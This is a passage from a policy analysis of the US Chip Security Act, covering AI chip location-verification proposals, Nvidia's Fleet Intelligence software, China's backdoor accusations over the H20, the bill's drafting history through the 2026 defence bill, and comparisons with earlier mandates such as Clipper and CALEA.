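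Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as historical proof. It wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system's software, that escrow had created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and that a government backdoor had undermined users' confidence. The points about escrow and confidence are fair, but the flaw that Matt Blaze found let users evade government access rather than listen to other people's calls. Clipper is better evidence that customers reject an unwanted feature than that attackers will exploit it. The Greek wiretaps would have been a better example of exploitation by attackers.

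Nvidia also claimed that the policy of fixing weaknesses rather than creating them had until recently been "universally held and beyond question". But American telephone companies have had to build in wiretap access since 1994, and security researchers have questioned that requirement for most of that time.

Some of Nvidia's examples had little to do with the bill. The company mentioned game consoles and casino machines, but the draft excluded consumer hardware and edge devices (those that run AI outside data centres) and did not require kill switches, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. More importantly, Nvidia did not discuss location checks. It came closest when it accepted phone features such as "find my phone", on the grounds that they are optional software that the user controls. This left the company free to offer something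 similar for its chips.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Four months later, in December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs an open-source program that sends readings from each GPU to an outside cloud service. Staff can watch for overheating, spikes in power use and failing parts, and check that all the machines have the same software settings. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

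The service's dashboard also showed where the chips were, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* noted, but only for operators who signed up. Nvidia had already demonstrated a tracking function in private and planned to estimate a chip's location from signal delays, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, citing Reuters. Nvidia's public statement, however, described the service as a way to monitor the health and inventory of GPUs.

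An optional program was consistent with what Nvidia had written in August. It was also of little use against smugglers, who would not install it.

### Is tracking feasible?

Three months after Nvidia announced its software, its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, questioned whether tracking could work. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 3 March, the association's president, John Neuffer, rejected blanket mandates for features he called "untested" and "potentially infeasible". He warned that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

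The objection that location checks were "untested" was partly right. Google reportedly tracks its own chips in data centres it runs itself, so it has no reason to deceive the system. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, from Tom's Hardware, describes this tracking as a protection against theft. Nobody had tried location checks on millions of chips belonging to other companies, some of which might want to hide them.

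Trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because the associations were opposing the deployment that would provide the proof. Regulators could avoid the problem by starting with one chip model or one region. The fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia conceded less than the fund suggests, since software can be easy to write and still fail against a determined smuggler.

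Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia went further in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer. But he has an interest in the bill, and his account remains unconfirmed. The conversations he describes were also about whether Nvidia could build the feature, not how well it would catch smugglers.

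Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. On 30 November, eighteen days after the magazine published his account, Nvidia began to do so, announcing that it would require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

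Nvidia announced the new policy a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress. The announcement also came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over chip smuggling. Bloomberg described the policy as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

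Nvidia's account of smuggling changed just as quickly. In October it declined to tell MIT Technology Review directly whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

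Nvidia can no longer easily argue that a basic location check is infeasible, but a company rule is much weaker than a law. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. Nvidia decides which customers must use it and could relax the requirement once Congress loses interest, and its competitors have no such duty. The requirement also weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025, because foreign neoclouds can no longer choose whether to run Fleet Intelligence, even though it is still software.

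Six companies that support the bill wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 that it would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. These companies sell tracking technology and would gain customers from a mandate, so their letter is poor evidence of what chip designers or chip buyers want. The bill's lead sponsors made much the same prediction in a March letter to the Commerce Secretary, released by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), but conceded that "no tool is foolproof". The prediction would come true only if BIS approved exports more readily for chips with location tracking.

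Opponents have a financial interest too, because a chip designer earns the same from a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it. According to the CAIS Action Fund, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

### China's summons over the H20

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again in July after Huang lobbied for it, according to CPO Magazine. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed features for location tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator also referred to American lawmakers'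 calls for tracking.

The H20 was designed before the bill was introduced, so the bill could not have changed it. But the bill's supporters had helped make the accusation plausible. Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology needed for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. He meant that a mandate would be cheap and quick, but a Chinese official could take him to mean that a software update was all it would take to make the chips report to Washington. Nvidia could deny having added any such function, but few customers could check.

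Sales of the H20 never recovered. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia told suppliers to pause work on it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia earned about $50 million in revenue from the H20 in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In the fiscal year before the restrictions, its sales in China had averaged more than $4 billion a quarter. When the United States moved to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked it at first, although Beijing later approved some purchases.

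### How much of the loss was due to tracking

US export controls explain why Nvidia lost H20 sales between April and July 2025, and they have kept its best chips off the legal Chinese market throughout. Washington could also tighten them again for reasons unrelated to tracking. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) describes a bill that would halt licences for the more powerful chips for at least 30 months. But export controls do not explain why Chinese companies bought so few H20s after Washington decided to allow the sales.

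China's policy of favouring its own chipmakers explains more of Nvidia's lost orders than suspicion does. The regulator's accusation was about the H20, but officials also steered buyers away from other Nvidia models, and each lost order was an opportunity for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Officials may have come to distrust everything Nvidia made, but the black market suggests that many Chinese companies did not. A company that seriously expected a remote shutdown would be unlikely to buy chips from smugglers, since it could not return them. Government offices and state-owned companies may be more cautious, so Nvidia could still have lost some orders because of suspicion.

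The tracking proposal probably gave Beijing a useful public argument for something it already wanted to do. That is a smaller effect than Nvidia's supporters could claim from the timing alone, and dropping the bill would probably not bring the sales back. Chinese officials also had a reason to oppose location checks, which they had no need to mention. The checks could expose diverted chips, whereas a chip sold to China with a licence would pass because it would be where it was supposed to be.

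### Buyers outside China

Resellers and customers in other countries have mostly complained about licences rather than tracking. Richard Rudometkin is an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the November export rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and put customers who had already passed background checks through another layer of compliance. He was much less worried about Fleet Intelligence, and said that if promising to install it helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

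This is one reseller's view, but his company sells the chips, whereas the six companies that wrote to Congress sell tracking. His view fits the CAIS Action Fund's response to the claim that tracking will drive customers away. The Fund argues that if officials cannot tell which chips are being diverted, they have to restrict sales to whole countries or tolerate smuggling, and that broad restrictions also push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The November rule is one such restriction, though location checks would not address all of BIS's reasons for it, which included limiting remote access.

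Gulf buyers appear willing to accept some oversight in return for supply. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Earlier that year, after a trip to the region with President Trump, Huang said that countries and companies wanted to keep buying Nvidia's technology and so "monitor themselves very carefully", Fortune reported. He offered this as a reason not to worry about diversion, but it also implies that these buyers would accept considerable checking to keep their access.

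Buyers in India and Europe have said less about the proposal, but that is weak evidence that they accept it, because a company that needs an American licence has good reason not to criticise American policy. Nvidia's new requirement should give a clearer indication, since it will apply to European neoclouds such as Nebius in Amsterdam, which can compare what the software requires of them with the cost of using other chips.

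### Would location checks make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, made a detailed security case against the bill as first introduced. Its main concern was for governments, armed forces and businesses in the United States and allied countries, which use the same chip models as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in the location function might learn where those chips were, or use the function to disrupt or disable them. Older chips might still have the flaw long after security teams had lost any easy way to fix it.

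The Center also warned that the mechanisms would need extra components and power, which could slow the development of advanced models. That may be true of designs with new hardware, but it hardly applies to a software update that answers an occasional message. The Center also repeats Nvidia's mistake about Clipper by saying that the flaw Blaze found gave unauthorised people access through the backdoor.

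Supporters reply that a signed location answer is neither remote access nor a kill switch. The server's message contains no request for the chip's data and no command to stop working, and even a stolen signing key would not by itself let anyone run programs on the chip. The CAIS Action Fund adds that the owner would control the software, which would use existing chip-management channels. The company would receive the results and have to tell the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts also think location checks are possible without compromising security.

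This describes the check well when it works as intended, but attackers look for ways to make software do something else. A program that accepts messages from a network may contain a mistake that lets an attacker take control of it with a specially written message, and a mandate could put the same mistake in millions of machines. Data centres already face this risk, because their operators run software for remote attestation and fleet management, which attackers can probe in the same way. A small addition to that software should add a small risk if someone keeps updating it.

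The location records pose a more distinctive danger, because a database of where the world's advanced chips are would interest a foreign intelligence service, much as wiretap systems interested the Salt Typhoon hackers. A position accurate to about 50 miles would reveal little about most commercial data centres, because buildings that large are hard to hide. Disclosure would be riskier for military sites. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the bill would let facilities kept offline use site audits or company certification instead.

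Existing monitoring software can reveal more than a location check would. Fleet Intelligence collects power readings, which, as the CAIS Action Fund points out, can show when a company is training a model. Some customers evidently accept this because the readings help them run their data centres. A location check gives them nothing comparable, and Clipper failed mainly because it offered buyers no benefit.

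### Which designs the criticism reaches

The security criticism is much stronger against some designs than others, mainly because a successful attacker would gain such different powers.

| Design | What a successful attacker could gain | How far the criticism applies |
|---|---|---|
| Site audit or company certification | Records of where chips are | Very little, because nothing new runs on the chip |
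| Response-time location check | Chip locations, false answers and possibly a way in through faulty code | Partly |
| Fleet monitoring software | All of these, plus power use and other signs of what chips are doing | Somewhat more |
| Offline licensing or a kill switch | The power to stop lawful chips or keep smuggled ones running | Fully |
| Guarantee processor | The data passing through the processor, or the power to block it | Fully |

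The Center for Cybersecurity Policy took several of its examples from the more powerful designs, including offline licensing and a feature from a RAND report that would limit the number or type of other chips a chip could communicate with. A fault in that feature could break up a legitimate data centre's network, and a faulty licence system could stop chips that hospitals or essential services depend on. These objections are serious, but the bill required neither feature. It told officials to study whether they could modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, and the Center went too far in writing that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch.

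On the other side of the debate, the CAIS Action Fund overstates the bill's protection against kill switches. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes says only that the law may not be "construed as requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip's function. The clause does not ban kill switches, so it would not stop a manufacturer from installing one by choice, and Congress could add a requirement later.

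A location mandate might also lead to stronger controls, because a smuggler can keep a chip from answering by cutting its outside connection. David Leppik, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security, observed that if a Chinese server farm blocked such connections, a remote feature would have to either do nothing or disable the chip. Under the location bill, a disconnected chip would keep working. If officials found that thousands of chips had stopped responding, they would be tempted to ask for chips that shut down when they could not report.

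Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would return to his 2025 licensing idea with a bill in 2027 requiring a valid licence before an advanced GPU could connect. The Center's warnings about health care and critical infrastructure would apply directly to that bill, though they are hard to defend as objections to a check that times a chip's reply.

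## The Chip Security Act from first draft to the defence bill, May 2025–December 2026

The Chip Security Act began in May 2025 as a short bill with a six-month deadline and a single requirement, that exported AI chips carry location verification. By June 2026 the bill was 24 pages long, and exporters might be able to comply without changing the chips. A House committee had approved it unanimously, and supporters were trying to add it to the NDAA.

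Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the effort in the House. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip before export. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was in the wrong user's hands, or had been tampered with.

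### How the text changed

The 15 July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year and added the first limits on what Commerce would have to require. In August, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) adapted that draft for the defence bill then before the House, but Congress passed that year's bill without it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text in March 2026. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) reworked the measure for the next defence bill.

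| Provision | May 2025 | July and August 2025 drafts | Committee text, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations allow |
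| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical; no examples | Site audits, company certification, response-time checks, others | Site audits, company attestations, response-time checks, others | Same as March |
| Reports to BIS | Required, on credible information | Required, on credible information | Required when a check fails | Optional: Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
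| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It "shall" require them | It "shall" require them | It "may" require them | It "may" require them |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The change from "shall" to "may" makes only a limited difference, because even the 2025 text let the Secretary decide whether any stronger mechanism was appropriate, and a reluctant Secretary could have found none. But if the Secretary did find one appropriate, that text would have made it compulsory within two years. Under the later versions, Commerce could find a mechanism appropriate and never require it.

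The scope of the study narrowed too. The May 2025 version would have required Commerce to examine "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. By August both requirements had been removed. The 2025 versions would also have let Commerce recommend stronger mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it chose. The June 2026 amendment replaced that purpose with American technology leadership and attention to industry's feedback. But it kept the original's broad provision for Commerce to study "any other method" it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

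A less obvious change narrowed the violations that the bill aims to detect. The original bill covered chips that were anywhere other than the place named in the licence application. The later texts cover diversion to a destination of concern, which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, a list that includes China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A response-time check can meet this test more easily, because the response to a server near the declared site only has to show that the chip is not in China or another listed country. However, a chip licensed for Malaysia could turn up in Thailand without failing the check, even though smugglers often move chips through such countries on the way to China.

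Two edits between March and June 2026 weakened the measure further. The committee text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would have made Commerce write a rule that "includes a reporting requirement", but under the June text the rule "may include" one. The committee text also called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June text requires it only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce would write. Commerce could recommend only mechanisms that are feasible and cost-effective and that preserve American technology leadership, so a sceptical department would have several grounds for requiring little.

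### The timetable

Under the June amendment Commerce would work through the following stages. The dates assume that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

1. Commerce starts an assessment at once, consulting chip companies, security and privacy experts, and academics. It reports to Congress within 210 days, by late July 2027, on the mechanisms it plans to propose and what they would cost.
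2. It publishes proposed regulations within 270 days, by late September 2027, and asks for comments.
3. It issues a final rule within a year, by the end of 2027. From then on, chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad must have an accepted mechanism.
4. It finishes its first study of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and repeats the exercise each year for three years.
5. If it decides to require any stronger mechanism, it does so within two years of completing the study, which could mean the end of 2030.

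The third stage refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. In November 2026, Nvidia decided to make foreign neoclouds use its location software. If the Act passes, Commerce could cite that software as a technique in use before enactment, which would make it harder for a company to argue that the first requirement calls for something nobody has built.

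The August 2025 version was also unfinished in two places. It gave Commerce two years to carry out its study but required the report on the results after one. Beside the clause on chip records, someone had typed the question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June 2026 amendment corrected the mismatched deadlines but defined the record only by its contents.

### Does an exporter have to change the chip?

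The Act would create a monitoring mandate only if its definition of a chip security mechanism requires more than site visits. The May 2025 text accepted a "physical security mechanism" but still required location verification. The July draft listed site audits and company certification among the accepted methods, and every later version has kept both.

The June amendment lets a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, attest that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce must first be satisfied that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them, including when it repairs or disposes of them. Commerce can also accept attestations from any other organisation it considers reliable. Attestation would probably be open to a large American cloud provider with data centres abroad, but not to a small reseller in Southeast Asia.

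Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require, so exporters could not simply pick the cheapest. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. For example, it might accept attestations from Microsoft in Germany but insist on response-time checks for a new data centre company in Malaysia. Commerce has not yet written the rule, and depending on what it requires, the statute could lead to a built-in feature in a large share of exported chips or in almost none.

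The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) took the flexible reading, describing the mechanisms as "potentially including" audits, attestations or location trackers. It estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the committee's text, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That sum appears to leave no money for a government-run network of landmark servers, which could cost as much in a single year by the higher of the IAPS researchers' estimates.

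The office's figure also leaves out most of what companies would spend. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and are not entitled to one, so under federal budgeting rules a new licence condition is not a "mandate" whose cost the office must count. The office did find a small private mandate, because companies without licences would have to answer Commerce's questions. It expected this to cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year, since the companies would already have the information.

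### The limits on Commerce

The July 2025 draft introduced a list of things that nothing in the Act should be read as directing Commerce to do. The June 2026 version has six entries. Commerce would not have to:

- require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside an approved area), or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity;
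- require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware;
- apply the rules to factories that make chips for other companies, such as TSMC;
- cover products that nobody designs or markets for AI data centres;
- give up any of its other enforcement powers;
- apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

These entries address much of the criticism that Nvidia and security groups had made of the original bill. The hardware limit fits the response-time check, which manufacturers can deliver as an update, and would mean the first requirement does not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Separate definitions exclude ordinary central processors and network switches.

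None of the six limits is a ban. The amendment gives the Secretary discretion to require stronger mechanisms, and a future Secretary could argue that choosing to require geofencing is different from being directed to require it. Opponents would answer that Congress plainly meant to keep such features out, and they would have the stronger argument about intent. Legislators could settle the matter by replacing "construed to direct" with "construed to authorize".

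A court might never decide the question. The June text applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on agency rulemaking and judicial review. Companies and privacy groups relied on that kind of review when they challenged the FCC over wiretaps and the broadcast flag. Chip companies could still bring a constitutional claim, but they would have much less chance of overturning a rule on the ground that Commerce had explained it badly. The consultations that the amendment requires partly make up for this, but they would be hard to enforce.

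Leaving out chips inside the United States removes a large group of potential opponents, since American data centres would have no new duty. It also leaves a gap, because a smuggler who buys chips from an American reseller and ships them abroad without a licence has no reason to install a location check first. Manufacturers could close the gap by putting location-check firmware in every chip, but the Act would not require them to.

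### The waiver, foreign data laws and the record

Commerce could waive any requirement of the Act, and so in effect all of them. Under the June amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would first have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and conclude that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's existing powers have failed to deal with competing foreign chips that escape the requirement. The Secretary would then give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with detailed figures to support the decision.

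Under the 2025 drafts, Commerce could waive the requirements only after issuing a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and finding that the rule had not solved the problem. It would then have had to give Congress seven days' notice. The newer waiver no longer depends on that rule, but it requires more findings and longer notice. In either version, Congress would only be notified, and it would have to pass another law, probably over the president's veto, to stop a determined administration from using the waiver.

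The amendment also addresses countries with data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain information within the country. A location check may send data about equipment across a border, and an American record of foreign customers would send more. Commerce's proposed regulations would have to explain how companies could comply in such countries, "providing flexibility" where local law calls for a new approach. One possibility would be to keep the timings on a server in the country and send only the result abroad. The clause gives foreign governments no veto over the checks, but exporters could cite it if a customer's lawyers objected.

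Every version has allowed but not required Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. The 2025 text would have let Commerce demand this information only from people with an export licence or other authorisation. The June text extends the demand to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. This would help investigators follow a chip through several resellers and make any record Commerce kept much more complete. The amendment also applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which protect licence information from public disclosure but not from hackers.

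Buyers have no guaranteed reward for cooperating. The 2025 drafts mentioned faster licensing for products with stronger mechanisms. The June text mentions only "incentives" and calls for Commerce to recommend ways of relaxing controls for chips that include a mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to refuse more licences under the committee's version, whereas the sponsors had predicted more exports. Both could be right if BIS refused more suspicious applications and approved the rest more quickly, but the text does not require this.

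### A smuggling case and a committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro over the alleged smuggling scheme. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the legislation new urgency. The case was particularly useful to supporters because the alleged scheme involved replica servers, which cannot send a signed reply to a location check.

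Sources differ on how the committee voted on 26 March. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote that afternoon. *UNANIMOUS*, from Congressman Bill Huizenga's office, gives the result as 42–0. The legislative record reproduced by CongressDocket, which is the better authority, shows a recorded vote with the same figures. House committees often take a voice vote first and hold the recorded vote later in the day, which would explain the discrepancy.

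Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, presented the bill as a condition for selling chips abroad rather than a way to stop sales. He said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States was going to export chips, it needed confidence that they "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". That argument could appeal to members who wanted fewer exports as well as those who wanted more. The softer text must have helped too. By March a member could vote for the bill without voting for a kill switch, a hardware redesign or even compulsory location tracking, much as members in 1994 could vote for CALEA without defending Clipper.

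The vote was unanimous even though industry still objected. The Semiconductor Industry Association had published its statement against blanket mandates three weeks earlier.

### Into the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the bill is a good place to attach measures that might never get floor time on their own. Huizenga's June amendment was for the House bill, but progress was more visible in the Senate.

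In mid-July, multiple unnamed sources said the Senate manager's amendment would include the Act, according to a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). A manager's amendment is a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of a bill, so inclusion usually means that senior senators have agreed. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had led the push.

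Two other measures were in the package. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The three bills have moved together since. This has helped the Chip Security Act by combining the support for tougher controls, but it has also hurt it, because some companies that could accept location checks have strong reasons to fight a ban on sales. Negotiators had already cut the AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, and the Chip Security Act could also change again before a final vote.

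On 14 July Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips. They opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The Trump administration had not publicly stated a view on the three chip measures by then. Within days, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

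By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Supporters then turned to the negotiations over a final version. American Compass, a conservative policy group, published a letter asking congressional leaders to keep all three measures, arguing that China was exploiting gaps in the existing controls.

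### The Nvidia scandal and the November rule

The Megaspeed scandal put Nvidia at the centre of the debate in November 2026. Until then, the Act's supporters had mostly blamed smugglers, resellers and server makers. Legislators could now ask how carefully Nvidia had checked a customer, and whether to leave such checks to a company that profits from each sale.

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did. The BIS rule of 16 November adds licence requirements for five more countries, limits sales to foreign data centres, and gives companies until mid-February 2027 to comply. If the Act became law at the end of December, its first requirement would come about ten months after that.

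Opponents of the Act can argue that the rule shows BIS already has the powers it needs, while supporters can cite the rule as the kind of blanket restriction that tracking might replace. The Act's first report to Congress would have to include any recommendations for relaxing controls on countries that receive chips with a mechanism, which could lead to the restrictions on the five countries being eased. The Act would do less about remote access, which the rule also targets. Commerce would assess ways to detect chips that someone had illegally "accessed", but the actual requirement in the June text covers only diversion.

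Tim Scott of South Carolina, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, the day Huang testified to the committee, according to a Political Wire report citing Politico. The committee oversees export controls in the Senate, so negotiators would have struggled to include the measures against Scott's wishes. The timing suggests that the scandal made it easier for him to support them, although he may have decided earlier.

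Political Wire reported in a headline that day that Cotton would push an investigation of Nvidia even if it implicated President Trump. Such an inquiry could keep legislators interested in chip smuggling after the defence bill is finished. It could also make the White House less willing to sign a law whose sponsors present it as a response to the affair.

### Too much for a defence bill, or too little?

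Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for leaving the measures out. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) called for a defence bill that protects American technology without harming the AI chip industry. A "clean" bill here is one without unrelated or contested additions. The objection to such additions has some force, because a member who dislikes one chip measure can reject it in the final package only by voting against the whole defence bill. It is weaker for the Chip Security Act than for many riders, because a committee had examined the measure and voted on it separately.

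Whether the Act would harm the industry depends on which version Congress adopts. The May 2025 bill could have forced manufacturers to change their products within six months and later add further features not yet specified. The June 2026 amendment gives a year's notice, includes a waiver for competitiveness and has no compulsory second stage. That text alone seems unlikely to do serious damage to the industry. Opponents have more reason to worry about the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales directly, and about what Congress might add later.

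Others think the measure now requires too little. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objected that the March text provides for "periodic" audits without requiring random ones or visits at short notice. Owners who know the date can move chips before inspectors arrive, or bring in replicas. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. The Singapore data centre that emptied soon after Nvidia inspected it supports the concern. But Commerce could require surprise visits under the same wording, so the problem could be fixed in the regulation as well as in the statute.

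Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long, and assumes that pressure from industry extended them. A year is not unusually long for a rule that needs public comment, especially compared with CALEA, which gave carriers four years that stretched to many more. The second stage is harder to defend, because almost four years could have passed since enactment by the time Commerce had to act on a stronger mechanism. That is about as long as a leading chip stays in use for training the most advanced models. In that time, several generations of chips could reach customers abroad with only the first, basic check.

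Rehman wants Congress to require the record of locations and users, both for current enforcement and because it could help to verify a future treaty on AI. The researchers who designed location checks have pointed out that such a record would make missed replies easier to interpret. It would also create a list of sensitive sites, which worries security specialists. Letting Commerce decide whether to require the record postpones that dispute.

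The critics' more general complaint is justified. BIS can already attach conditions to export licences, as it did in January 2026 when it required laboratory tests for chips bound for China. Much of what the Act would add is an obligation to act by a set date. Each "shall" changed to "may" removes part of that obligation. The June amendment made even the reporting of failed checks optional, which weakened the obligation further than the text Rehman criticised.

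### The position on 6 December 2026

Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill in the first week of December, with the text due that month. The Senate manager's amendment and Scott's endorsement gave the Chip Security Act its best chance so far, but it still needs a place in the agreed text, votes in both chambers and the president's signature. If it misses this bill and Congress does not pass it separately, the House and Senate versions will lapse when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

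The licensing bill that Representative Foster plans for 2027 would go further, because Commerce could stop a chip by declining to renew its permission. The present Act says it does not direct Commerce to impose this kind of control, so Foster would need to persuade Congress to go beyond a compromise that many members may have accepted because it left such controls out. Passing the Act first could still help him, since a working system of identity and location checks would supply much of the information a licensing authority needs. Opponents can use the same fact against both bills, and Foster announced his plan while negotiators were still deciding whether to accept the Act.

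## Which features went with survival and which with reversal

Many of the choices in the Chip Security Act, such as how much to leave to exporters and who keeps the records, also came up with earlier devices. The table compares twelve earlier cases, starting with those that lasted. "Goal" means that the government set what a product must achieve, and "design" means that it specified how. "Secret" means that the government concealed the technology or the order. The substitutes column shows whether customers at home or abroad could get a comparable product without the feature.

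| Case | Outcome | Legal basis | Goal or design | Workings | Who holds the data | Who pays | Benefit to owner | Observes or disables | Substitutes | Industry already regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap law (CALEA), 1994– | In force, used | Statute | Goal | Open | Carrier | Government, then carriers | None | Observes | No | Yes |
| 911 location, 1996– | In force, used | Agency rule | Goal | Open | Carrier | Carriers | Clear | Observes | No | Yes |
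| V-chip, 1996– | In force, little used | Statute | Mixed | Open | Nobody | Set makers | Clear | Blocks, if the owner chooses | No | Partly |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), 1999– | In use, no mandate | None | Makers' choice | Open | Owner | Buyers | Clear | Both, for the owner | Yes | No |
| British notice to Apple, 2025– | Cut back, in court | Order under statute | Goal | Secret | Apple | Not public | None | Observes | Yes | No |
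| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Withdrawn | Executive act | Design | Secret | Government | Buyers | None | Observes | Yes | No |
| US key recovery rules, 1996–2000 | Reversed | Executive act | Mixed | Open | Private keyholders | Makers and users | Slight | Observes | Yes | No |
| French key escrow, 1996–99 | Reversed | Statute | Design | Open | Approved third parties | Users | None | Observes | Yes | No |
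| Broadcast flag, 2003–05 | Struck down | Agency rule | Mixed | Open | Nobody | Device makers | None | Restricts copying | No | Partly |
| Pentium III serial number, 1999–2000 | Reversed by maker | None | Maker's choice | Open | Any website that read it | Intel | Slight | Observes | Yes | No |
| FBI order to Apple, 2016 | Withdrawn | Court order | Design | Open | Police | Unsettled | None | Observes | Yes | No |
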